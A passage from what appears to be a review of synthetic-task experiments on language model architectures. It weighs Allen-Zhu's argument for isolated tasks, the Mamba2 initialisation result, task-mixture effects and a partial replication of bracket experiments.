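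Testing one skill at a time doesn't show how skills compete for training time and capacity. Allen-Zhu replies that ordinary text mixes so many skills that differences between architectures disappear, and compares synthetic tasks to physics experiments in a vacuum. This is an argument by analogy, but the noisy results at 1.3 billion parameters give it some support. Using several tasks also helps, because it can show that a method's benefits are narrow. A method of setting Mamba2's initial weights, designed for recall and longer inputs, had no measurable benefit on Allen-Zhu's other tasks and often did harm. The dataset of many parities that reproduces smooth scaling curves is designed to keep its skills separate. Rubin's results show that the value of a task can depend on what else is in the mixture, which single-task experiments can't reveal.

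Researchers may also choose tasks because they show an effect. Allen-Zhu designed the tasks, the Canon layers and the large-scale tests, and left out tests of length generalisation as too unstable. The small-task paper appeared in May 2025, before Allen-Zhu released the large transformers in July, and the recipes, code and results are public. These facts count in favour of the results, but independent repetition is a better safeguard. When Riazhskykh and colleagues repeated the bracket experiments, they reproduced most of the English gains, but only 13 of the 40 set-ups in other languages gave a consistent gain.
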